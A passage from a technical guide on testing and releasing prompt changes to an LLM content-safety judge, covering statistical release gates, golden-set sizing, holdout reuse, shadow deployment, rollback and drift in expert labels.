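A rule that no must-stay verdict may change would block nearly every release. A judge with 2% jitter flips about 7 of 340 verdicts even when the prompt is unchanged, and its chance of flipping none is 0.98³⁴⁰, or about one in a thousand. At 0.7% jitter, the lowest that Weng and colleagues measured in their main experiment, an unchanged prompt would still pass only 9% of the time.

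**McNemar's test** is a standard way to compare two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same cases. Say that after a rewording, 10 must-stay cases are newly wrong and 3 are newly right. The test ignores the other 327 cases, on which both prompts were right or both were wrong. If the rewording had no effect on accuracy, each of the 13 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 3 or fewer heads in 13 tosses is

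(1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 2¹³ = 378 / 8,192 ≈ 0.046

A one-sided test, which looks only for a decline, gives a p-value of 0.046, so a gate that blocks only on results significant at the usual 5% level would block the prompt. A two-sided test doubles the p-value to about 0.09, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, and the same gate would release the prompt. The team has to choose between the tests before it sees the results.

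A p-value of 0.09 doesn't show that the rewording is harmless. The net loss is 7 cases, or 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about zero to 4.1 points. A gate that blocks only edits shown to be harmful becomes easier to pass as the golden set shrinks. With five or fewer changed verdicts, the exact two-sided test can't be significant at the 5% level even if every change is for the worse, so a team could get almost any edit through by testing it on 20 cases.

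The team can instead require evidence that the new prompt isn't much worse than the old one. It sets the largest loss it would accept, say 3 points, and releases the prompt only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the loss is below that. In drug trials, this is called a non-inferiority test. In this example the upper end is 3.8 points, so the release has to wait for a better prompt or more cases. A smaller golden set gives a wider interval, which makes the test harder to pass.

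Each case should enter the test only once. If the team ran each prompt five times, it can use the majority verdict for each case. Counting every run separately would make the 13 changed cases look like as many as 65 independent pieces of evidence.

A fixed minimum score makes more sense for must-flip cases than a comparison with the old prompt, because the old prompt applied different rules.

### How many cases are enough

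Commey recommends a golden set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to rerun after every change but large enough that it should detect regressions with confidence. Commey later estimates that detecting a 5-point difference in pass rate takes 400 to 600 cases per prompt, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. These figures can both be right because a small set can detect a large fall in pass rate.

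In Commey's suites, for example, Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 on the document questions is significant (p < 0.001) whichever individual answers changed. The other model, Llama 3, fell from 19 to 16 with the full "improved" prompt. The p-value for that 10-point decline is at least 0.25 whichever answers changed, so the suite can't show whether the decline is real.

The estimate of 400 to 600 appears to assume separate cases for each prompt. A regression suite runs both prompts on the same cases, so it needs fewer if few verdicts change. By the usual formula for McNemar's test, detecting a net loss of 5 percentage points takes about 220 cases if 7% of verdicts switch between right and wrong, and about 470 if 15% do. A set of 200 is therefore nearly enough for a judge with little jitter, but a set of 50 is far too small.

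Whether a test set is large enough depends on the size of the smallest group on which the gate makes a decision. The medicines set has 380 decided cases but only 16 newly permitted posts. A set of 200 with the same mix would have about eight.

### ease.ml/ci and its successors

Engineers worked on this problem before companies used language models as judges. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a trained model, as software teams test each change to their code. The user writes a release condition based on the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy, and the share of predictions on which the two differ. The user also sets an error tolerance ε and a permitted probability δ that the estimation error exceeds ε. The system then calculates how many labelled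 cases the test needs.

For one accuracy figure, the basic formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true accuracy is:

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With a tolerance of one percentage point and δ = 0.0001, the formula requires about 46,000 labels. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number required. At the more usual δ = 0.05, the 340 must-stay cases give a tolerance of 6.6 points and the 40 must-flip cases give 19 points. The formula is conservative, but a few dozen cases still provide little precision.

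If two models give the same answer on a case, that case can't affect the difference in their accuracy. Renggli and colleagues use this to reduce labelling. The team runs both models on a large unlabelled pool and labels only the cases where they disagree. (McNemar's test leaves out unchanged cases for the same reason.) If the models differ on at most 10% of cases, 2,188 labels are enough for a one-point tolerance. Labelling them takes about three hours at the five seconds per label that Renggli and colleagues assume. Policy experts are slower, and the same job would take them about 55 hours at 90 seconds a case, the pace of the annotators who marked guidelines in Ruggeri and colleagues' trial.

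One of the most popular conditions among the system's users required the new model to be more accurate and to change only a small share of predictions. This suits a rewording or a new judge model, but after an amendment it can block a correct judge. In the medicines example, a perfect judge would have to change 56 of the old prompt's 380 verdicts, 36 because of the amendment and 20 to correct old errors. That is about 15%, so a 10% limit would block it. A limit on changed verdicts should therefore apply only to the must-stay cases.

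Because the system works with intervals, a condition can be true, false or unknown, and the user decides in advance whether "unknown" passes. Renggli and colleagues found that most users checking for a minimum quality let uncertain results through, since they only wanted to catch obvious blunders. A safety team may prefer to block uncertain results.

One trial applied three differently written conditions to eight successive models from an emotion-recognition competition. All three resulted in the seventh model being chosen, which was consistent with the models' accuracy on the test data. The basic formula would have required 44,268 labels for this trial, while the optimised version needed about 5,500.

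More recent work applies the same ideas to systems whose answers vary from run to run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes pass, fail and inconclusive verdicts for AI agents, and counts a drop in performance as a regression only if it is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the team sets. Detecting a 10-point drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss takes about 100 runs per scenario, or about 5,000 runs for 50 scenarios.

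Sequential testing reduces the number of runs needed by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it saved 78% of the runs.

Running a safety judge many times is easy, but expert labels are scarce. A hundred runs on one post offering free amoxicillin would show how reliably the judge catches that post, but not whether it would catch other such posts. Sequential testing would be more useful where experts label cases in batches, because they could stop labeling once the results were clear enough to decide.

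### Writing the gate

A gate needs a list of the events that start a run. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, uses an assistant in a clinical research platform as a case study and names three triggers:

- a new model or model provider;
- a change to the prompt templates or to the way the system ranks the documents it retrieves;
- a major update to the documents themselves.

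For a safety judge, the list should also include any edit to the policy text, the examples, the output format or the software that reads the judge's replies.

Zhou suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change, running the full suite after a switch of provider but only part of it after a minor prompt edit. Running only part of the suite is risky for a safety judge, because moving an exception to the front of a clause was enough to change verdicts in Weng and colleagues' tests. The team can save effort on expert work instead, since a rewording requires only a check that it changes no labels.

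The gate for the medicines release might look like this, with invented limits:

| Condition for release | Limit | New prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly prohibited posts flagged | At least 20 of 24 | 23 | Pass |
| Newly permitted posts passed | At least 13 of 16 | 12 | Fail |
| Net loss on must-stay cases, upper end of the interval | Below 3 points | 7.2 points | Fail |
| Never-fail cases | Right in all five runs | All right | Pass |
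| Unreadable replies | Below 1% | 0.3% | Pass |

A gate that required only that the total not fall would have released this prompt, because the total rose from 85% to 89%.

To set the limits, someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a tablet giveaway than to block a legitimate pharmacy, which statistics can't determine. Zhou prescribes no thresholds and acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations.

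Tian and colleagues give an example of a fixed standard, an informedness score 5% higher than a non-expert reviewer's. None of the eight model and prompt combinations in their published comparison would meet it. The best, GPT-5 with the balanced prompt, scored 3 points below the single reviewer, and only the majority vote of three reviewers would pass. A standard that high can block a prompt that is much better than the one in use, so it makes more sense as a long-term target than as a condition for each release.

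#### Cases that may never fail

Some errors are serious enough to block a release regardless of the other scores. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines measures such as task success, policy compliance, cost and speed into a weighted score for an AI application, but also makes policy compliance a hard gate. For example, an application that asks a customer for a password can't make up for it by being fast.

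Maiorano tested the gate on a system that routes customer support tickets, using two deliberately damaged prompts on each of two datasets. The gate blocked all four. One of them improved routing accuracy by 7 percentage points and task success by 3 but lowered policy compliance by 8.

The experiment doesn't show how often the gate would block a harmless edit. In another of the four cases, compliance fell by only 2 points on about 60 tickets, a difference of one or two tickets that could easily be random variation. An ordinary prompt revision in the study also cut compliance by about 8 points on both datasets, from 97% to 89% and from 96% to 88%. Maiorano discusses that revision in terms of routing accuracy, task success and speed. The gate had blocked a damaged prompt after a fall of the same size, so it would probably have blocked this revision too.

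A safety judge's never-fail cases should be severe and obvious, such as an open threat to burn down someone's house. Even on these cases, the judge's verdicts can vary between runs. If there are ten such cases and the judge gets each one right 99% of the time, it has only a 61% chance of making no mistakes in five runs of all ten. The team should therefore add a case to this group only after the current judge has got it right in many repeated runs. If the judge can't do that for an open threat, the platform should add another safeguard for threats, such as a keyword rule or human review, rather than relax the release requirements.

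#### Too many limits

Every extra limit adds another chance of a false alarm. If a gate tests ten clauses separately, each with a 5% chance of failing by accident, it will block about 40% of harmless changes. Renggli and colleagues divide the permitted error probability among the conditions, which makes each test stricter and requires more labels. With a small golden set, it is better to let only a few limits block a release and use the scores for individual clauses to decide which cases to read. An expert can read all 22 of the medicines prompt's newly wrong verdicts on must-stay cases in about half an hour, and will probably learn more about the fault from them than from a p-value.

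#### Overriding the gate

The person who wrote the prompt has an interest in releasing it. Zhou recommends clearly assigning who designs, runs and reviews the tests, for example by dividing the work among developers, an independent validation team and subject experts. Zhou also wants written rules for what to do after each kind of result, such as blocking the release or calling for further review, because otherwise good tests may not affect what a company does.

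Overriding a failed gate is sometimes justified, because blocking a release can also do harm. If the medicines prompt fails, the old prompt stays live, and it gets only 4 of the 40 must-flip cases right. One workable arrangement is to let the policy's owner accept a failed limit for a fixed period, in writing and with the failing cases listed. Human reviewers can check posts about medicines during that period. The owner should not be able to accept failures on never-fail cases unless another safeguard already covers them.

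### Running both judges on live traffic

A prompt can pass every limit and still cause problems once it is live, because the golden set contains only situations that experts thought of or found, and users change their behavior in response to a new rule. For example, once the platform exempts licensed pharmacies, some private sellers may start calling themselves pharmacies.

It is also hard to judge a release gate from its own record. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 runs of a gate over four weeks, of which 36 ended in approval and 2 in a recommendation to roll back. The tests found errors that ordinary software tests had missed, such as descriptions of features that didn't exist. But only evidence from real use can show whether the 36 approved versions were sound.

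Zhou recommends a **shadow deployment** for high-risk uses, in which the new system runs alongside the existing process and its outputs are recorded without anyone acting on them. For a safety judge, the old and new prompts both read the same live posts, and only the old prompt's verdicts take effect. As with ease.ml/ci, the experts then need to label only the posts on which the two disagree. In this invented example, the judges read 100,000 posts and disagree on 1,500:

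| Disagreement | Posts | Posts labelled | New judge right | Estimated right verdicts | Estimated wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new judge flags the post | 1,100 | 150 | 45 (30%) | 330 | 770 |
| Only the old judge flags the post | 400 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 320 | 80 |

The new judge would be right on about 650 of the disputed posts and wrong on about 850, a net increase of 200 errors, give or take 170. It would wrongly flag about 770 permitted posts. At 90 seconds each, the 300 labels take seven and a half hours, slightly more than the extra time it took to relabel the whole medicines set instead of only the tagged cases.

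A shadow run doesn't reveal errors that both judges make. If both miss a giveaway written in slang, they agree, and nobody labels the post. The team should therefore also label a random sample of the posts on which the judges agree. Some of the disagreements will be random variation between runs, and running the old prompt twice on the same posts shows roughly how many.

### Staged release and rollback

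Commey advises releasing a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic first and watching error rates, response times and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. Zhou also recommends defining the stopping criteria in advance. For a safety judge, useful signals include the share of posts flagged under each clause, successful appeals and user reports. Appeals may take longer than two days to arrive, so a team that relies on them needs a longer first stage.

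A staged release works well for a rewording, because the rules are the same for everyone. With an amendment, it puts two policies in force at once, so one user may lose a post that another is allowed to keep. A platform can avoid this by doing more of its checking in a shadow run and then switching everyone on an announced date.

If the new prompt goes wrong, the team has to **roll back**, which means restoring the previous version. In Maiorano's example, an edit removed a policy reminder from a prompt, and the rate of policy violations in the tests rose from zero to 12%. The remedy was to revert the edit and add a test for that fault. Rolling back a safety judge works only if the team has kept the whole earlier configuration, including the policy text, the prompt, the output format and the exact model version. If the provider has withdrawn that model, the old prompt may behave differently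 on its replacement.

Rolling back an amendment also brings back the old rules, which may be unacceptable if the law required the change. In that case, the platform can keep the amended policy and send the affected posts to human reviewers until the prompt works.

Restoring the old prompt doesn't undo the verdicts the faulty one already gave. If the platform stores the prompt and policy versions with every verdict, it can find the posts the faulty version removed or let through and judge them again.

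## Keeping the suite valid through successive policies

A golden set starts to go out of date as soon as experts finish it, and it does so in four ways:

- **Content changes.** Users invent new slang and new ways around a rule, so the stored cases look less and less like live posts.
- **Labels cite old clauses.** After three amendments, a must-stay case may still have the right label but a recorded reason that refers to deleted text.
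- **Old mistakes persist.** Nobody rereads a label that no amendment has touched.
- **The prompt comes to fit the cases.** A team edits the prompt, checks the score and keeps the edits that raise it. After many rounds, the score says more about these particular cases than about live content.

A team can find the first three problems by reading the cases. The fourth is harder to notice because its only sign is a rising score.

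### How repeated tuning inflates the score

In the medicines example, the new prompt passed 12 of the 16 newly permitted posts, and the gate required 13. Suppose that the judge's true pass rate on such posts is 75% and that no rewording of the prompt changes it. The team tries several rewordings and keeps the one with the best score. If the results of each attempt are independent, the best score rises anyway:

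| Rewordings tried | Chance that at least one reaches 13 of 16 | Average best score on the 16 posts | Average best score on the 340 must-stay cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 75% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 93% | 87% | 91.3% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 93% | 92.5% |
| True score on new posts | – | 75% | 89.4% |

Five attempts are almost certain to produce a prompt that passes the gate, even if the judge has not improved. The inflation is much smaller on the larger group, about 3 points after 20 attempts.

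Real tuning differs from this model in two ways. Rewordings of one prompt share most of their errors, so chance alone adds less than the table shows. But people read the failures and write sentences to fix them instead of editing at random, which can bring the score on those 16 posts to 100% while improving the judge little on other posts.

Experiments with prompts show the same gap. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models on tasks such as legal classification and mathematics. Across the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the cases used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on cases the optimizer never saw. In one legal task, accuracy rose 12 points on the first group and fell 2 points on the second. When Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimizer the test cases as feedback,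 the resulting prompt scored 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without them.

Small sets can be unreliable for tuning and comparing prompts. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts tuned automatically on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the untuned prompt scored 62.4%. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development cases right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out cases.

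Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tuned the prompt of a judge, which makes their test the closest to a safety team's situation. The judge rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully a sentence matched its source data. The researchers labelled 540 cases by hand and revised the prompt until one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, followed their labels more closely. They then ran the final prompt on 108 other labelled cases and with four other judge set-ups. The table gives weighted kappa against the human labels:

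| Judge | 540 tuning cases | 108 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview (used for tuning) | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |

Only the judge that took part in the tuning got clearly worse, and the researchers suspect overfitting. The other four held steady on the same 108 cases, so those cases were probably not harder. Still, the sample is small, and DeepSeek's share of exact matches fell by only 7 points, which could be chance.

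*TextReg* (2026) reports that overfitted prompts tend to grow longer and to collect narrow instructions that suit particular samples. In a safety policy, such an instruction might allow advertisements for hair-loss tablets at £15 a month. Because the prompt is also the policy, adding this instruction may change the correct verdict on other posts. If it does, someone has amended the policy without relabelling those posts.

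### The reusable holdout

In statistics, a holdout set is the cases an analyst sets aside for a final check. The check is valid only once. If the analyst uses the result to choose the next model, later checks on the same cases are no longer independent.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing a holdout set can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier can predict coin tosses with better than 50% accuracy on new data, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had already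 used that set to check the attributes.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. For a safety judge, it would work like this:

1. The team scores a prompt on the tuning cases, which it can read freely.
2. The software scores the same prompt on the holdout and compares the two results.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points plus a little random noise, the software returns the tuning score. The team learns only that the two are close.
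4. If they differ by more, the software returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

A prompt that scores 92% on the tuning cases and 91% on the holdout would be reported as 92%. One that scores 96% and 88% would be reported as near 88% and would use up part of the budget.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the budget runs out. The number of holdout cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks, so checks that don't reveal overfitting add almost nothing to the number required. But the constants are so large that 20 checks, with a budget of five, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, require more than 20 million cases. Dwork and colleagues say the settings from their proof aren't meant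 for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment, where a holdout of 10,000 was enough to prevent overfitting. The guarantee also assumes that the cases are a random sample from the population of interest, and a golden set full of rare and borderline posts doesn't meet that condition.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015) dealt with a narrower problem in *The Ladder*. In machine-learning competitions on sites such as Kaggle, teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the team can't learn from small rises and falls.

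The Ladder guarantees less than Thresholdout. It keeps the reported best score close to the true score of the best submission so far, but it doesn't estimate the scores of the other submissions. With *k* submissions and *n* cases, its error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whereas an attacker can make an ordinary leaderboard wrong by about √(*k*/*n*). For 340 cases and 20 submissions, the proven bound allows an error of more than 40 points, so it provides no useful guarantee for a golden set of that size.

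The rule is still useful. One version has no settings to choose and sets the margin to the standard error of the difference between the two submissions on the same cases. Counted in cases, that is roughly the square root of the number of verdicts that switched between right and wrong. If a new prompt changes 13 must-stay verdicts, it needs a net gain of more than 3.6 cases, so 9 corrections against 4 new errors count as progress and 8 against 5 do not. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated use.

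Blum and Hardt's data also give a reason not to exaggerate the danger. In a Kaggle contest on photo quality, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions against a public set of 3,600 cases, and the public scores matched those on a private set within normal statistical variation. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new version scores well above their best are already doing roughly what the Ladder does. However, a safety team with a few hundred cases has less room for error than Kaggle had with 3,600.

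If several engineers tune prompts at once, they should share one best score so far. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds.

### A tuning part and a sealed part

Most teams will do better with a simpler arrangement that splits the golden set into a tuning part that prompt writers can read and a sealed part that they can't. Writers can test their edits on the tuning part as often as they like. When a prompt is ready for release, someone else tests it on the sealed part, and the release gate uses that result.

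*AutoRefine* (2026) uses a similar three-part division for a judge of computer code. A language model reads the judge's disagreements with the labels on about 125 training cases and proposes edits to the prompt. Results on a separate validation part determine which version to keep, and a test part is kept out of the process. The process repeats at most five times, a length cap stops the prompt from growing, and every new reason to fail a case must come with a reason to pass one. A safety team that edits its prompt by hand could adopt the last rule, which discourages edits that make the judge flag everything.

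Some details decide whether a sealed part works:

- **Keep pairs together.** If "spare inhaler, you can have it" is in the tuning part and its permitted twin is in the sealed part, the writers have practically seen both.
- **Balance the clauses.** Each part needs must-flip cases in both directions and must-stay cases from every clause.
- **Write more cases.** Half of the 16 newly permitted posts is eight, and a judge that gets all eight right could still have a failure rate of 31%.
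- **Limit the openings.** A team that runs every draft on the sealed part is back in the table above, where five attempts gave a 93% chance of passing.
- **Replace what people have read.** If an expert reads the sealed failures to help fix the prompt, those cases now belong in the tuning part.

A prompt that scores 95% on the tuning part and 87% on the sealed part has probably overfitted, as long as the two parts are equally difficult. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for language models used as judges, lists tuning results and the rule for when to stop tuning among the items developers should report.

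Pinterest's engineers test prompt revisions on a fixed golden set, and Tian and colleagues do not describe keeping any part of it hidden from the engineers. Both GPT-5 prompts in the comparison came from this process, so their scores may be somewhat too high relative to those of the human reviewers, whose answers nobody tuned to the set.

If the prompt quotes a case as an example, that case and its twin must not count toward the score. Suppose the medicines team quotes four of the 16 newly permitted posts. The judge copies the right verdict for those four and gets 9 of the other 12 right. It passes the gate with 13 of 16, although its score on posts it hasn't seen is still 75%. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) follows the right procedure with very little data. The researchers drew examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of 30 labelled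 cases and measured the judge's agreement with people on the other 10. When a team compares an old prompt with a new one, it should remove cases quoted in either prompt from both scores.

### Pinterest's two monitoring tracks

Pinterest also tests its judge when the prompt hasn't changed. It uses two tracks because a judge can get worse when either the content or the software changes.

| Track | Cases | Judge and prompt | What a significant drop suggests |
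|---|---|---|---|
| Content drift | Only those added in the newest release of the golden set | The ones in use | Users are posting things the judge can't handle |
| System stability | The frozen version that set the baseline for the current policy | The same ones as in the baseline run | A pipeline bug, a changed dependency or random variation |

A drop on the first track starts an investigation and may lead to a new prompt. A drop on the second leads engineers to look for a technical fault.

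*Who Drifted* (2026) supports using frozen human labels on the stability track. When a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, scores on two sets of text ratings rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, although the texts and human ratings had not changed. A team should also compare individual verdicts, because a total can hide new errors. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity detection in which updates to hosted models broke 10.9% of individual predictions. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions still broke.

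The first track is harder to interpret. Pinterest deliberately chooses new cases that look unlike those already in the set, so the newest batch may be harder even if live content hasn't changed. A prompt that overfits the older cases would also score lower on new ones. A team can check for overfitting by running the judge on a sealed part of the set from the same period as the tuning cases. If the judge does badly there too, the prompt is the more likely cause. Adding a small random sample of recent live posts to each release would help with the selection problem, since every sample would be drawn the same way.

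### When the labellers' criteria shift

Neither track detects when the expert labellers' idea of what counts as a violation changes but the policy text does not. If that happens, the newest labels will follow a slightly different rule from the oldest.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this **criteria drift**. They watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's outputs, asks the user to grade some outputs, and then picks automatic checks that agree with the grades. The task was to extract names of things from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading.

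The drift took two forms, and five of the nine participants showed both. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted a criterion to fit what the model was doing. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, which keeps the labels uniform but makes them wrong by the grader's current standard.

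The same thing could happen with the medicines policy. An expert labels "Free antihistamines, help yourself from the box on my porch" as a violation on Monday. By Thursday, after 50 similar posts, they feel the ban was never meant for hay-fever tablets, and they label the next one as allowed. Both labels cite M1 and the same policy version.

Later studies have found similar behaviour but haven't settled its cause:

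- *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) saw criteria change among both domain experts and lay users. It asks whether people were really refining their standards or only reacting to the particular outputs in front of them.
- *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) logged how users of another tool revised their criteria. They often made them more specific, though some made them broader.
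- *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators of chatbot answers still disagreed in a third round, after the researchers had simplified the task. Some gave different reasons for identical scores.
- *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats drift as a reason to derive scoring rules from examples, and criticises tools that require users to state criteria in advance.

Participants in these studies invented their own criteria, often in a single session. Policy experts start from a written rule and usually have more practice, so they may drift less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would stop the drift, because their participants' criteria depended on the outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that the rule hasn't settled.

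To detect drift, a team can mix 20 old cases into each new batch without marking them. If experts now label four of them differently under the same policy version, the team should stop and find out why. If the new reading is better, the policy's owner writes it into the clause and the experts relabel the earlier cases, much as Shankar and colleagues suggest regrading after criteria change. If the owner rejects the new reading, the experts correct the recent labels. Either way, the decision goes into the policy text, where the judge can read it.

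### Maintenance rules

Proofs and experiments support keeping part of the suite sealed, although none of the experiments used a safety judge. The other rules are based mainly on practice, with some indirect evidence.

Labels and prompts should change in separate steps, each with its own reviewer. If a prompt edit raises the must-stay score from 304 to 310 and the same update changes six labels to match the judge's verdicts, the whole gain may come from the labels. If the team instead changes the labels first and rescores the old prompt, any later gain comes from the new prompt. Separate steps also make reviewers less likely to approve a batch of labels just because the new prompt agrees with them, which is how snapshot tests go wrong. Shankar and colleagues suggest that a colleague approve each change to automatic checks, as in code review. They didn't test this, but online workers in a study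 by Schroeder and colleagues moved their labels towards a model's suggestions, which is indirect evidence for separating the two steps.

Retired cases stay in the archive under their old policy version, as Pinterest's frozen releases make possible. The team can use the archive to reproduce old scores and to diagnose faults. If the judge does badly after an amendment, the team can rerun the old prompt against the old labels. If that score has also dropped, the model or the software has changed too, so the amendment can't be the whole explanation. Archiving retired cases is established practice, and storage costs almost nothing.

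Each real failure should become a case, because it shows a situation that the set didn't cover. Suppose the team adds 20 borderline posts that the live judge got wrong, and the judge gets posts like these right about half the time. On a rerun, the unchanged prompt will get about 10 of them right. If the team edits the prompt before the rerun, it will credit the edit for gains that would have happened anyway. Running the old prompt on the new cases several times gives a fair baseline. The failure belongs in the tuning part, since the writers will have read it, and an expert can write a new pair on the same clause for the sealed part.

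After each amendment, someone who didn't write the labels should audit a random sample of the must-stay cases. This matters most for a team that relabels only the tagged cases, because a wrong label elsewhere can survive every amendment. If 17 of the 340 must-stay labels are wrong, a sample of 60 will contain three of them on average and will miss them all only about 3% of the time. Without a correction, a prompt that decides those 17 cases correctly would appear to lose 5 points, more than the 3-point loss that the gate allows. These numbers are hypothetical, and how many wrong labels a real golden set contains is an open question.

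Expert time needs a budget, because each of these rules uses some of it. At 90 seconds a case, with two experts labelling each one, a year's work on the medicines set might look like this:

| Work | Cases a year | Hours for the two experts together |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel all 400 cases after each of four amendments | 1,600 | 80 |
| Label 40 new boundary cases per amendment | 160 | 8 |
| Label 50 recent live posts a month | 600 | 30 |
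| Label real failures | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 2,460 | 123 |

The total leaves out adjudication and the time spent writing cases. If the team adds all 860 new cases to the set, relabelling it after four amendments the following year will take 252 hours instead of 80. The team then has to either retire cases that no longer test anything, or relabel only the tagged ones and rely on the audit for the rest.
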